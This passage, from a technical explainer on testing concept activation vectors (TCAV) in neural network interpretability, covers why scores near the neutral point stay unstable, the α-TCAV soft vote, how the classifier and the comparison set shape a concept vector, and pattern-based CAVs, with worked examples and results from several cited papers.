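Similar results in several layers are weaker confirmation than they seem, because all the layers use the same concept pictures, and an accidental feature of those pictures can lower the score in every layer. *Explaining Explainability* nevertheless treats consistent scores across layers as grounds for more confidence, since the significance test is repeated in each layer. Disagreement between layers is still informative. In the melanoma classifier, the score for rulers was above the baseline in one layer and below it in another, although the CAVs were almost equally accurate, and the paper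 draws no conclusion about the influence of rulers.

The rank test can account for this dependence. The analyst runs the same random concepts through all the layers and records each concept's most extreme score across them, measured in standard deviations of that layer's baseline. Suppose the lowest score for the sea comes from one of five layers, and 10 of 200 random concepts are at least as extreme in that layer. The p-value for that layer alone is 11/201, or about 0.055. If 34 of the random concepts are at least as extreme in one or more of the five layers, the p-value for the whole search is 35/201, or about 0.17.

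## Why scores near the neutral point stay unstable

Wenkmann and Garreau show that training each CAV on more random pictures makes the CAV and the sensitivities more stable, but that the score can still change from one refit to the next. The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, and noise, however small, can flip the sign of a sensitivity close to zero.

### How the CAV and the sensitivities settle

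Wenkmann and Garreau measure the variability of a CAV by adding up the variances of its components across random comparison sets. When the CAV is a difference of means, all of this variation comes from the mean of the N random pictures, because the concept pictures stay fixed. The variance of a mean of N independent values is proportional to 1/N, so going from 50 random pictures to 200 cuts the variance to a quarter and the standard deviation to a half.

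Logistic regression has no such simple formula. Wenkmann and Garreau use the fact that the training objective has zero gradient at the fitted CAV, and expand this condition around the vector that the CAV approaches as N grows. The remaining error is then roughly an average of N independent terms, one per random picture, so it becomes normally distributed and its variance falls as 1/N. The proof requires the random pictures to lie on all sides of the concept set's mean and to have few extreme activations. It also assumes that the CAV converges to a fixed vector, and establishes only how fast it does so.

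The variance of each sensitivity falls at the same rate, as in their formula gᵀΣg / N.

Two limits apply. The first is that the concept pictures are also a sample. For difference-of-means CAVs, Schnoor and colleagues give the covariance as

Σ_r / N + Σ_c / n

where Σ_r and Σ_c are the covariances of the random and the concept activations, and n is the number of concept pictures. If both kinds of picture vary equally and n is 50, raising N from 50 to infinity only halves the variance. In a separate experiment, Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept pictures and found that larger concept sets also steadied the CAV and the sensitivities.

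The other limit concerns support vector machines (SVMs), whose training loss in Wenkmann and Garreau's analysis is an average over all pictures. A fixed concept set's share of that loss therefore shrinks towards zero as N grows. The limiting vector is perfectly stable, but it depends only on the random pictures and so contains no information about stripes. Analysts can avoid this by keeping the sets equal in size or by giving both classes the same total weight.

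### How the score can stay unsettled

Suppose one photo's sensitivity settles at a value μ as N grows, with a standard deviation of σ/√N over refits. If the noise is normal, the probability that the photo counts as positive is

Φ(√N × μ / σ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The table shows this probability for three photos.

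| Settled sensitivity μ | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1σ | 38% | 16% | Under 0.1% | Practically 0% |
| −0.01σ | 49% | 46% | 38% | 16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first photo soon counts as negative in almost every refit. The third always remains equally likely to count as positive or negative, even though its sensitivity approaches zero. Wenkmann and Garreau call such inputs borderline points.

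Borderline photos make the score vary more when their sensitivities change sign together. Suppose 80 of 100 zebra photos have clearly negative sensitivities, and the other 20 are equally likely to be positive or negative each time the CAV is refitted. If the 20 signs varied independently, the score would average 0.10 with a standard deviation of only 0.02. If they all changed together, the score would be either 0 or 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A correlation of 0.5 between each pair of borderline sensitivities across refits gives a standard deviation of about 0.06. Some correlation is normal because all the photos share one CAV.

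A score of 0.5 can therefore be stable. If half the photos have large positive sensitivities and the other half large negative ones, every refit gives 0.5. In case C, the earlier example in which 90 of 100 photos have negative sensitivities smaller than the noise, the score is 0.10, but the next refit could easily give 0.90.

Wenkmann and Garreau present the role of borderline points as an intuition rather than a theorem, and it needs some qualification. They describe the points as lying on or near the boundary, but only a photo whose sensitivity settles at exactly zero keeps flipping indefinitely. The second photo in the table just takes a very long time to settle. A photo with a gradient of zero never flips, because its sensitivity is zero for every CAV. If the settled sensitivities of a large class form a smooth distribution around zero, the band in which photos can still flip narrows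 as N grows, so the score should gradually steady. The score can plateau permanently only if a group of photos settles at exactly zero, though a group very close to zero is enough to produce an apparent plateau at the set sizes analysts use.

### The measured plateaus

Wenkmann and Garreau tested their predictions on images, tabular records and text, and on models that combine images with text. The concepts included striped, zigzagged and dotted textures for images, sex for census records, and groups of adjectives for film reviews. They varied N from 10 to as many as 300, measured the variance across 10 CAVs at each setting and repeated the measurement up to 10 times. They then fitted the curve a/N + b to the variances, where b is the level at which the variance would stop falling.

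Even with unlimited random pictures, a single-run score would have a standard deviation equal to the square root of b. The values of this standard deviation for several of their models are as follows.

| Data and layer | Logistic regression | SVM | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, ResNet-50, layer 2 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Images, ResNet-50, layer 3 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Text, BERT, encoder layer 2 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
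| Text, BERT, encoder layer 4 | 0.15 | 0.19 | Under 0.001 |
| Census records, input layer | Not given | 0.27–0.28 | 0.14 |
| Census records, first hidden layer | Not given | 0.23–0.31 | 0.02 |

The plateaus range from negligible to severe. A concept that averages 0.5 could easily score 0.2 in one run if the standard deviation is 0.27, but instability could not explain that score if the standard deviation is 0.02.

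These fits don't fully support Wenkmann and Garreau's summary that the variance of the score stays roughly constant in most settings. For logistic regression in layer 3 of ResNet-50, the fitted variance falls about tenfold, from 0.0084 at N = 10 to 0.0008 at N = 300. The values of b are also extrapolated from at most 300 random pictures, so they don't show whether the variance levels off permanently or keeps falling slowly.

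Borderline photos may not be the only cause of the SVM plateaus, because the SVM vectors themselves stabilize little as N grows. In layer 2 of ResNet-50, the fitted variability of the CAV falls by 37% between N = 10 and N = 300 for an SVM, compared with 86% for logistic regression and 95% for a difference of means. If the vector keeps moving, even moderate sensitivities can keep changing sign.

### Replacing votes with probabilities

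In the standard score, each photo in effect casts a vote of 0 or 1. Schnoor and colleagues propose a softer vote. They divide each sensitivity by its own noise and apply the normal distribution function:

t(x) = S(x) / τ(x)

α-TCAV score = average of Φ(κ × t(x)) over the class

Here τ(x) is the standard deviation of the sensitivity of photo x across CAVs, and κ controls how sharply the vote changes around zero. As κ goes to infinity, the votes become 0 or 1, which gives the standard TCAV score. With κ = 1, a sensitivity 3τ(x) below zero counts as 0.001, one 0.2τ(x) below zero counts as 0.42, and one at zero counts as 0.5. If a photo's gradient is zero, τ(x) is also zero and can't be divided by, so Schnoor and colleagues assign the photo a vote of 1/2.

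For a difference of means, the analyst can compute τ without a large covariance matrix. The steps for one zebra photo are:

1. Take the dot product of the photo's gradient with the activations of every striped and every random picture.
2. Subtract the mean of the random pictures' products from the mean of the striped pictures' products. The result is S(x), for a CAV that has not been rescaled.
3. Divide the variance of each group's products by the number of pictures in the group, add the two results and take the square root. This is τ(x).

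Suppose the products have a variance of 0.50 for 50 random pictures and 0.18 for 50 striped ones. Then τ² = 0.0100 + 0.0036 = 0.0136, so τ is about 0.117, and a sensitivity of −0.35 is about 3τ below zero. The ratio t has the same form as the statistic in Welch's t-test, applied to the pictures instead of to the scores from refits. It doesn't depend on the length of the CAV, since doubling the vector doubles both S and τ.

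With κ = 1, Φ(t) is the probability that the photo's true sensitivity is positive, provided that the noise is normally distributed, its size is known, and the analyst considered every value of the true sensitivity equally plausible before seeing the data. Wenkmann and Garreau's theory justifies the normal distribution for one photo when N is large. Photos differ in both their true sensitivities and their noise, so the theory doesn't justify a single normal distribution for the whole class, and each photo needs its own τ.

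The soft vote also brings the random-concept baseline back to an average of 0.5, even when many photos have zero gradients. This is because Φ(t) + Φ(−t) = 1 and zeros count 1/2 in both directions, so reversing a CAV turns a score of s into 1 − s.

But a baseline is still necessary. If the concept set is a random draw, the true sensitivity is zero, t follows a standard normal distribution, and Φ(t) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. In a layer where all photos have the same gradient, one meaningless concept in ten therefore gets an α-TCAV score of 0.10 or lower. This is better than the standard score, which would be 0 for half of the meaningless concepts.

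As with the t-tests, refitting with one fixed concept set leaves out the variation due to the concept pictures. If the analyst estimates τ from such refits, using sets of equal size, the estimate is too small by a factor of about 1.4, and about 18% of meaningless concepts in the same layer score 0.10 or lower.

### Three low scores recomputed

Cases A, B and C all had a standard TCAV score of 0.10. To apply α-TCAV to them with round numbers, we set κ = 1 and assume every clear sensitivity is 3 noise units and every slight one is 0.2.

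| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 positive photos | Clear: 0.999 each | Clear: 0.999 each | Slight: 0.579 each |
| 90 other photos | Clearly negative: 0.001 each | Zero gradient: 0.5 each | Slightly negative: 0.421 each |
| Standard TCAV score | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **α-TCAV score** | **0.10** | **0.55** | **0.44** |

Only case A keeps its low score. In case C, the score moves close to 0.5 because the signs are too uncertain to support a claim of negative influence. In case B, it rises slightly above 0.5, consistent with stripes never lowering the output there. With the noise levels given earlier, the scores would be 0.10 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.40 for C.

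Cases B and C end up near 0.5 for different reasons. The analyst knows that 90 derivatives in case B are zero, but doesn't know the signs in case C. Counting each zero as 1/2 hides this difference, so the separate shares of positive, negative and zero sensitivities remain useful.

The α-TCAV score measures confidence in the sign of the effect, not its size. It takes magnitude into account, as Schnoor and colleagues say, but only relative to the noise. With enough pictures, the slight sensitivities in case C would also amount to 3 noise units and the score would return to 0.10, although the influence would still be negligible.

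### A test on bird photographs

Schnoor and colleagues compared the scores on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs with labelled attributes. They trained a non-linear classifier on the frozen features of a pretrained ResNet-18 network. Ten attributes, ten bird classes and three training runs of the classifier gave 300 combinations. For each combination they used budgets of 40, 160 and 400 pictures, and at every budget they drew new pictures and recomputed difference-of-means CAVs 250 times. For the multi-run score, they split each budget into five equal batches.

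Standard TCAV scores varied most between redraws. α-TCAV scores varied least with κ = 1/2, the value designed to match the average of a five-run score. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, so the smoothing mainly affected the confidence the scores indicated.

Class scores varied less with larger budgets for every method, including standard TCAV, though their variability fell more slowly than that of the CAVs. This is evidence against treating the plateau as a general rule. The statement in *α-TCAV* that the vote stays random, with even odds either way, however much data is added applies to an exactly neutral photo, not to every concept with a middling score.

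To test whether the soft votes work as probabilities, the researchers computed reference CAVs from separate pictures. They kept only the photos whose reference sensitivity was more than 2.576 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to 99% confidence in its sign. They measured each method's Brier score, the mean squared difference between the vote and the correct sign, coded as 0 or 1. A lower score is better, and a vote of 1/2 for every photo would give 0.25.

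The best κ depended on the reference. κ = 1 gave the best Brier scores when the reference pooled all the pictures with an attribute and all those without it. However, some attributes are more common in certain species, so a pooled CAV may partly encode species. A second reference compared birds with and without the attribute within each species and averaged the differences. With this reference, the more cautious κ = 1/2 generally did better. Both references are themselves CAVs, so the test measures agreement with a more precise vector, not whether changing the attribute would change the network's output.

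### Many small runs or one large one

The two papers give opposite advice on how to use a fixed supply of pictures. For a stable TCAV score, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random pictures among many independent runs of modest size and averaging the results. If the variance of a single-run score doesn't depend on the number of random pictures in the run, averaging s runs divides that variance by s, so splitting doesn't reduce precision. They tested this by dividing 2,000 random census records into varying numbers of subsets, and the average score became steadier as the number of subsets grew. In Captum, doubling the number of subsets made the computation take about 1.5 times as long.

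Schnoor and colleagues recommend training one CAV on all the pictures and applying the soft vote, because they say smaller runs produce noisier CAVs, which pull the average score towards 0.5. If a photo has a true sensitivity of q noise units when all the pictures are used together, this falls to q/√s in each run when the pictures are split into s runs. Their formulas give the following average votes for one photo, with standard deviations in brackets.

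| True sensitivity in noise units of the full supply | One run | 5 runs | 25 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.50 (0.22) | 0.50 (0.10) |
| −1 | 0.16 (0.37) | 0.33 (0.21) | 0.42 (0.10) |
| −2 | 0.02 (0.15) | 0.19 (0.17) | 0.34 (0.10) |
| −4 | 0.00 (0.01) | 0.04 (0.08) | 0.21 (0.08) |

For an exactly neutral photo, the average stays at 0.5 and the variance is divided by the number of runs, as Wenkmann and Garreau describe. For a photo at −2, splitting into 25 runs raises the average vote from 0.02 to 0.34. A class of such photos would appear only mildly negative, although one large run would get almost every sign right. Splitting into five runs even increases the variance for this photo.

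Wenkmann and Garreau disagree with Schnoor and colleagues largely because the two groups optimise different things. Wenkmann and Garreau keep the standard vote and minimise how much its average varies between repetitions, without counting the pull towards 0.5 as an error. They also recommend larger runs when the CAV itself has to be stable, for example to steer a model or remove a bias from it. Schnoor and colleagues change the vote and judge a score by its error as well as its variance.

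α-TCAV with κ = 1/√(s − 1) can reproduce the average score of s runs from a single CAV. Schnoor and colleagues prove that the variance of this score is never larger than that of the multi-run score. For a neutral photo, it is a third lower when s is 2 and about 36% lower when s is very large. The proof assumes that the CAVs from the batches are normally distributed, that their average equals the CAV from all the pictures, and that the analyst knows the true covariance. The second assumption holds exactly for differences of means with equal batches, but it generally doesn't hold for an SVM.

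Small runs pull low scores towards 0.5, so even many of them can hide a consistent negative influence. An analyst who uses the standard score can check for this by increasing the number of pictures per run. If the average drops from 0.34 to 0.19 and then to 0.02, noise from small comparison sets was hiding the negative signs. The scores of meaningless concepts can also drift to an extreme as runs get larger, so the random concepts need runs of the same size. One large run gives too few scores for a t-test, but the rank test needs only one score per concept and works with α-TCAV.

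### How much depends on the classifier

Aslam and colleagues attribute much of the variability to the method used to compute the CAV. They compared SVMs with SignalCAV, a method that for two sets of pictures gives the same direction as a difference of means. Their tests covered five datasets and four networks, with 30 CAVs per concept.

The average standard deviation of the scores was lower for SignalCAV than for the SVM in 11 of the 13 combinations of network and dataset. Averaged over all 13, it was 0.07 for SignalCAV and 0.15 for the SVM. The exceptions were two networks trained on SCDB, a set of synthetic images of geometric shapes. The standard deviation was 0.123 for SignalCAV and 0.120 for the SVM in one network, and 0.106 and 0.095 in the other. The p-values were higher for SignalCAV in the same two combinations.

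In one of their examples, a network classified portraits as blonde or not, and the concept was wearing a necktie, with portraits without neckties as the comparison set. Almost no blonde people in the data wear a necktie, so a network that used this shortcut should give neckties a high score for the non-blonde class. In the last convolutional block of Inception v3, SignalCAV scored 1.00 in every run, while the SVM averaged 0.533 with a standard deviation of 0.507, which matches 16 runs with a score of 1 and 14 with a score of 0. All the portraits had the same sign within each SVM run, but that sign was almost as likely to be negative as positive. Someone who fitted a single SVM could have reported a score of 0 and concluded that neckties count strongly against "not blonde".

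Aslam and colleagues explain the difference by noting that an SVM's boundary depends mainly on the pictures closest to it, so a few new random pictures can turn the vector, whereas a mean changes little. The larger plateaus that Wenkmann and Garreau found for most SVM scores are consistent with this explanation. But the classifier explains only part of the instability. For skin lesions in a DenseNet, SignalCAV only reduced the standard deviation from 0.31 to 0.23, so a low score could still easily occur by chance. When Wenkmann and Garreau changed only the random seed of the fit on census data, the results barely changed. In that setting, the sampled examples caused the variation, and the classifier determined how much it affected the score.

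If a low score disappears when the CAV is refitted, switching to a difference of means is an easy first step, but it doesn't guarantee a better vector. On ImageNet, scores from different layers often agreed more closely with each other when the vectors came from SVMs than when they came from SignalCAV. Aslam and colleagues suspect that the difference of means captured the concept less well there. They recommend SVMs for such data, even though the SVM scores varied more from run to run.

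## Low scores that come from the concept vector

It may be wrong to report a score of 0.10 for stripes as a result about stripes, even if the score is stable over refits and lies far outside the random-concept baseline. The analyst names a CAV after the pictures in the concept set, but the CAV points along whatever separates those pictures from the comparison set in one layer. If that is something other than stripes, or stripes together with something else, the score is correct for the CAV's direction but wrong as a score for stripes.

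### What the accuracy of a CAV shows

To check that the classifier has learned to recognise stripes, the analyst sets aside some striped and random pictures before fitting the CAV and measures how many of them the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy on the training pictures does not show this, because a linear classifier can separate almost any two sets of pictures it was trained on.

With test sets of equal size, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. A CAV near that level is no better than a random CAV, so a low score from it is not evidence of either negative influence or no influence. The accuracy may be low because the network represents the concept in another layer or in a form that no single direction captures, or because the concept pictures have too little in common. Accuracy also varies more by chance when the test set is small. Martin trains on 34 of 50 concept pictures and tests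 on the other 16. With 16 test pictures in each class, guessing has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so an accuracy has to reach about 68% to be two standard deviations above chance.

Schnoor and colleagues warn that accuracy can mislead when one set is much larger than the other. With 500 random pictures and 50 striped ones, a classifier that labels every picture random is right 91% of the time. Reporting accuracy separately for each set reveals the problem.

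If a share q of the random pictures show the concept, even a perfect detector misclassifies those pictures, which limits its accuracy to 1 − q/2. Martin found that CAVs for colours rarely exceeded 90% accuracy, possibly because the random photos also contained the colour. A share of 20% would produce that ceiling. These stray pictures affect the CAV's direction less than its accuracy. If the CAV is a difference of means and the stray pictures resemble the concept set, they shorten the vector without changing its direction.

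Accuracy also depends on the layer. In Martin's network, textures reached very high accuracy by mixed4, while scenes such as roads started much lower and improved gradually with depth. In its experiments on synthetic and everyday images, *Explaining Explainability* concentrates on CAVs with a test accuracy of at least 90%. That threshold is a convention, but analysts can compare their own CAVs with it.

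High accuracy shows that a linear classifier can decode the concept from the layer. Schnoor and colleagues distinguish this from whether the network uses the concept. Suppose stripes change only the first of a layer's two units and the zebra logit depends only on the second. A classifier could then recognise stripes perfectly, but every sensitivity would be zero.

Martin's CAV for bands in layer mixed9 scored 0 for zebra, even though it captured something visible. When he sorted zebra photos by their similarity to the vector, he judged that the sorting worked remarkably well. This makes it less likely that the score of 0 came from a meaningless vector, although he warns that people easily see what they expect in such rankings.

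An accurate classifier may be recognising the source of the pictures instead of the stripes. Testing it on pictures from the same collection can't reveal this, so testing it on striped pictures from another source is more informative.

### "Red" that also means "not blue"

*Explaining Explainability* introduced Elements, a set of synthetic images in which known concepts determine each class. Every image contains four shapes, each with a colour and a texture. An image belongs to the class "striped triangles" if it contains at least one striped triangle of any colour. The researchers trained a small convolutional network until it made almost no errors. They then fitted CAVs using concept sets in which all four shapes had the concept, with random Elements images for comparison.

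An image of four circles can't contain a triangle, so the circle concept should score low for the class "striped triangles". An image of four red shapes may or may not contain a striped triangle, so the score for red should not differ significantly from the baseline. In the unaltered data, only stripes and triangle scored high across several layers, as the researchers expected.

The CAVs of mutually exclusive concepts often pointed in opposing directions. The paper measures this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The CAV for red had a negative similarity with those for blue and green, so it encoded "not blue" and "not green" as well as "red". The paper attributes this to the network having learned that a single shape can't have two colours.

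The choice of pictures could produce the same pattern even if the network stored each colour separately. Suppose a layer has three units that count the red, green and blue shapes in an image. A random image has 4/3 of each on average, and an image from the red concept set has 4 red shapes and no others. The difference of means is

(4, 0, 0) − (4/3, 4/3, 4/3) = (8/3, −4/3, −4/3)

If a class's logit rises by 1 for each blue shape and ignores the other colours, its sensitivity to "red" is −4/3 for every image, so red scores 0. Red has no effect on this logit, and the score is low only because the concept vector also points away from blue.

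In this example, the cosine similarity between any two colours is −0.5. With k equally common colours it is −1/(k − 1), which gives −0.2 for six. In the Elements results, the negative similarities were also weaker with six colours and five shapes than with three colours and four shapes, and the researchers suggest that the number of options explains this. An analyst who gets a low score for one of several exclusive options, such as red, should therefore describe it as the effect of having red instead of the usual mixture of colours.

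### Concepts that occur together

The researchers also trained networks on two altered versions of Elements. In the first, only triangles could be red, but they could also be other colours. The similarity between the CAVs for red and triangle was slightly positive. In the second, every triangle was red and every red shape was a triangle. The similarity was then almost as high as that between refits of the same concept.

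In the network trained on the first altered version, red scored high for "striped triangles", along with stripes and triangle. Of 5,000 test images, 2,374 contained striped triangles, and the network misclassified none of them. The paper concludes that the network probably does not use red and that red's high score is misleading.

The lack of errors is only weak evidence that the network ignores red. Everything red in those images is a triangle, so a network that treated red as extra evidence for a triangle would make no mistakes either. Testing the network on striped red squares, which never occur in that version, could show whether it uses red. The experiment does show that a correlation in the training data can raise a concept's score without improving the network's accuracy. The same correlation could lower red's score for the class "striped squares", even if the colour had no effect,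 because a red CAV that points partly towards triangles would point away from squares.

The analyst can detect such entanglement by comparing the red CAV's dot products with pictures of triangles to its dot products with random pictures. *Explaining Explainability* found no clear difference in the unaltered data, but in both altered versions the random pictures had lower values. The triangles should preferably not be red. Otherwise, their dot products may be high simply because red is more common among them than among the random pictures.

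Real photographs contain many correlations of this kind. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) studied CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with 40 labelled attributes. CAVs pointed in similar directions for beards and neckties, which often appear together in pictures of men, and in opposing directions for moustaches and makeup, which rarely appear together. The networks in the study classified hair as blond or not blond, so a low score for neckties in the class "blond" could come from beards or other features common among men.

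Erogullari and colleagues fit all the CAVs together and add a penalty for similar or opposed directions:

loss = CAV loss + α × (sum of squared differences between the cosine similarities and their targets)

The target cosine similarity is 1 for a vector with itself and 0 for any pair of different vectors. A larger α makes the vectors more nearly perpendicular, but too large an α is likely to make them meaningless. The researchers therefore monitor how well each CAV still separates pictures with and without its concept. After 300 rounds of training, the vectors were almost perfectly perpendicular and separated the pictures nearly as well as before.

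The method removes only the overlap between labelled concepts. The penalty also doesn't determine which of two similar vectors is wrong, so it may turn a correct vector away from its concept. Success in the paper's applications, inserting concepts into images and suppressing shortcuts, does not establish that the new vectors give better TCAV scores. For a single low score, it is simpler to use a matched comparison, such as men with neckties against men without.

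### When layers disagree

A concept can score high in one layer and low in the next. For the Elements class "solid red squares", the shape "cross" appeared to have a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although the CAVs for shapes had accuracies above 93% in both. An image of four crosses contains no squares, so we would expect the low score. With an ordinary network, the analyst would not know which layer's score was right.

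To see how often this happens, *Explaining Explainability* computes a layer-consistency score for each pair of concept and class:

consistency = |2 × (share of layers with a score above the baseline − 0.5)|

It is 1 if all layers are on the same side of the baseline and 0 if they split evenly. With eight layers, a value of 0.5 means six are on one side and two on the other.

| | Elements | ImageNet |
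|---|---|---|
| Pairs of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Mean consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Pairs at or below 0.5 | 23% | 14% |
| Pairs at 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

If the scores for the eight layers tested on ImageNet fell above or below the baseline at random, the mean would be only about 0.27. Layers therefore usually agree, but an analyst who tests a single layer has a real chance of picking one whose score is on the opposite side of the baseline from others. The measure uses only which side each score is on, so a score just below the baseline counts as much as a score of 0.

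CAVs for the same concept can give contradictory scores in different layers without any of them being faulty. The paper proves that a step along a CAV can have the same effect as a fixed step in a later layer, for every input, only if the layers in between compute a linear function, possibly with a periodic function added. ReLUs don't meet this condition, because only active units pass the step on. The researchers suggest that CAVs from different layers capture different components of a concept. When they generated images to match the CAV for "car", earlier layers produced box-like shapes and later layers produced recognisable car parts. The "car" score for a class could therefore be low in an earlier layer, if boxes count against the class, and high in a later one, if car parts count in its favour.

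A low score therefore applies only to the layer where it was measured. If other layers give high scores, the analyst should report the disagreement rather than choose the layer that fits the hypothesis.

### What "absent" asks that "random" does not

The melanoma experiment in *Explaining Explainability* shows how much TCAV scores depend on the comparison set. The researchers took their concept pictures from a collection of skin lesion pictures in which experts had labelled clinical signs, such as streaks or blood vessels, as regular, irregular or absent. The researchers themselves labelled irrelevant features, such as rulers. Each concept had 70 pictures.

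With random pictures as the comparison, the CAVs for clinical signs had accuracies of only 50–65%. Random lesions that showed the sign would lower the accuracy to 1 − q/2, where q is the share that showed it, but q would have to be at least 70% to lower the accuracy to 65%. When the researchers instead used lesions labeled "absent", accuracy rose to 60–75%. The CAVs for rulers, dark corners and dark borders reached 80–90%.

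The new comparison set also changed what the CAVs represented. When CAVs were trained against "absent" lesions, those for concepts with opposite meanings were often the most similar. For example, the CAV for regular blood vessels had a similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular ones, and a negative or zero similarity with every other concept's CAV. This pattern disappeared with random comparison pictures. The researchers suspect that the opposite concepts' CAVs were similar because they used the same comparison set, and they conclude that the vectors do not represent the concepts they are named after.

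A small example supports their explanation and shows how the comparison set can change the sign of a score. Suppose a layer has one unit for the presence of streaks and another for their irregularity. Lesions without streaks are at (0, 0), those with regular streaks at (1, −0.5) and those with irregular streaks at (1, 0.5). The presence of streaks lowers the melanoma logit at a rate of 1, and irregularity raises it at a rate of 1, so the gradient is (−1, 1). In the mixed comparison sets below, half of the lesions with streaks have regular streaks.

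| Comparison set | CAV for irregular streaks | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| No streaks ("absent") | (1, 0.5) | −0.5 |
| Random, 30% with streaks | (0.7, 0.5) | −0.2 |
| Random, 80% with streaks | (0.2, 0.5) | +0.3 |
| Regular streaks only | (0, 1) | +1 |

The same concept set and network give a score of 0 in the first two rows and 1 in the last two. The "absent" comparison measures the effect of adding irregular streaks to a lesion that has none. The random comparison measures the effect of irregular streaks relative to an average lesion, so the result depends on how common streaks are. Testing whether irregularity itself matters requires the comparison in the last row.

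The CAV for regular streaks against "absent" is (1, −0.5). Its cosine similarity with the CAV for irregular streaks is 0.6, because both encode the presence of streaks. This similarity between opposites may be correct if the question is whether streaks are present, but it makes the names "regular" and "irregular" misleading.

In the melanoma study, the researchers conclude that neither set of CAVs gives meaningful TCAV scores for the clinical signs. The random comparison produced inaccurate CAVs, and the "absent" comparison produced CAVs with doubtful meanings. The scores still looked convincing, because irregular and atypical signs scored high for melanoma, as doctors would expect, and many clinical signs had consistent scores across layers with either comparison set.

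The scores may also look plausible because lesions with irregular signs are more often melanomas. A CAV for an irregular sign would then point partly towards "melanoma" itself and score high, while a CAV for a regular sign could score low because it points partly away from "melanoma". This could happen even if the network used neither sign. The analyst could check this by choosing concept and comparison lesions with the same diagnosis.

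The CAVs for the irrelevant features were more accurate, but the results were still weak. The network seemed to respond to dark corners, but the scores varied widely between refits.

### Why classifier weights can point the wrong way

Even with well-chosen pictures, a classifier's weights may not point in the direction in which the concept changes the activations. The classifier is trained to separate two sets, and it can often do this better by subtracting variation unrelated to the concept, which *Navigating Neural Space* calls a distractor.

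Suppose stripes raise a layer's first unit by 1 and leave the second unchanged. Brightness raises both units equally and is unrelated to stripes. A high value in the first unit could mean stripes or just a bright picture, so the classifier gives the second unit a negative weight to cancel out the brightness. If brightness adds a variance of 0.5 to each unit and independent noise adds another 0.1, the best weights for separating the sets are proportional to

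(1, −0.5 / 0.6) ≈ (1, −0.83)

Adding stripes without changing the brightness changes the activations by (1, 0). If the zebra logit is the first unit plus twice the second, its gradient is (1, 2), so this change raises the logit by 1. The logit's sensitivity along the classifier's weights, however, is 1 − 2 × 0.83, or about −0.67.

| CAV | Direction | Held-out accuracy | Sensitivity | TCAV score |
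|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | (1, −0.83) | 88% | −0.67 | 0 |
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 74% | +1 | 1 |

The accuracies assume normally distributed activations and many pictures. The more accurate CAV gives the wrong sign, and refitting it on new pictures would not correct this, because its weights converge to the wrong direction as the picture sets grow.

*Navigating Neural Space* proposes the pattern-based CAV to avoid this. A classifier predicts the concept label from the activations, whereas the pattern-based method predicts each unit's activation from the label. For unit j, the component of the CAV is

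v_j = covariance of a_j with the label / variance of the label

where a_j is the unit's activation. A distractor unrelated to the label has zero covariance with it on average, so it drops out. For a concept that is either present or absent, the result is the familiar difference of means.

The pattern-based method also handles differences in scale correctly. If a unit's activations become 1,000 times larger, the effect of stripes on that unit and the pattern-based component both grow by the same factor, while the weight from an unpenalised logistic regression shrinks by that factor. In the paper's experiments, rescaling the units before fitting brought classifier weights closer to the true direction, but the pattern-based CAVs were still closer.

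To measure the true direction, the researchers used pairs of images that differed only in the concept, such as a skin photograph with and without an inserted timestamp. Pattern-based CAVs matched this direction better than SVM weights did in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network and on three datasets. The SVM weights separated the images better, as in the example above.

The paper also tested TCAV on synthetic birds from the FunnyBirds dataset. Each of the ten classes had one defining part, such as a wing of a certain shape and colour, and all other parts were random. An accurate network had to use the defining part, so the TCAV score for that part should have been far from 0.5. Pattern-based CAVs gave the greatest possible distance from 0.5 in all three networks, while classifier-based CAVs did so in only one.

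One of the wing examples shows how this can make a concept's influence falsely appear negative. The researchers mapped how much each region of the image contributed to the sensitivity. The wing stood out with a positive contribution when they used the pattern-based CAV. With the classifier's weights in VGG16, negative contributions from noise outweighed the positive ones, so the total sensitivity was negative even though the wing defined the class.

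A difference of means removes only distractors that are unrelated to the label. If the striped pictures are also brighter on average, brightness remains in the vector. Erogullari and colleagues started from pattern-based CAVs and still found that beards and neckties overlapped. In the earlier ImageNet result, SVM scores agreed better between layers, so the difference of means may not always be better. An analyst can compute the vector both ways and compare the scores. If stripes score 0.10 with one method and 0.90 with the other, the low score depends on the method, and the analyst should not yet call the influence negative.

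### Where the concept appears and who chose the pictures

If the stripes in the concept set are always on the left, the CAV represents stripes on the left, and a low score may not apply to stripes elsewhere. *Explaining Explainability* found that a concept's score for the ImageNet class "anemone fish" fell on one side of the baseline when the concept images showed only the middle of the picture, and on the other side when they showed only the edges.

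The length of the CAV's weight vector at each position shows which parts of the image can affect the score. In the melanoma study, the CAV for dark borders had its longest weight vectors near the top of the image, which suggests that it did not represent borders on other sides well. Single CAVs often have uneven patterns that cancel out over refits, so the analyst should average the lengths over many CAVs.

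A concept's score also depends on which pictures are used to represent it. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier research in which CAVs fitted on different collections of pictures for the same concept had low cosine similarity. Many people would call Martin's banded pictures striped, but in mixed9 they scored 0 for zebra, while his striped pictures scored near the neutral value. An analyst who had labelled the banded set "stripes" would have reported a negative influence. A low score should therefore be reported with example pictures and, if possible, a second score from an independently collected set.

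## Checking a low score by changing the concept

Even with a sound CAV, a low score only describes how the output responds to a very small change in the activations. Adding or removing a concept such as stripes changes them much more, and the output can switch between rising and falling over that distance. The analyst has to change the concept and run the network again to learn how it affects the output.

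### Why a slope is not an effect

Let a be a picture's position along the stripes CAV, where 0 means no stripes and 4 means fully striped. Suppose the zebra logit depends on a in one of four ways, and all the zebra photos in the test have the same value of a.

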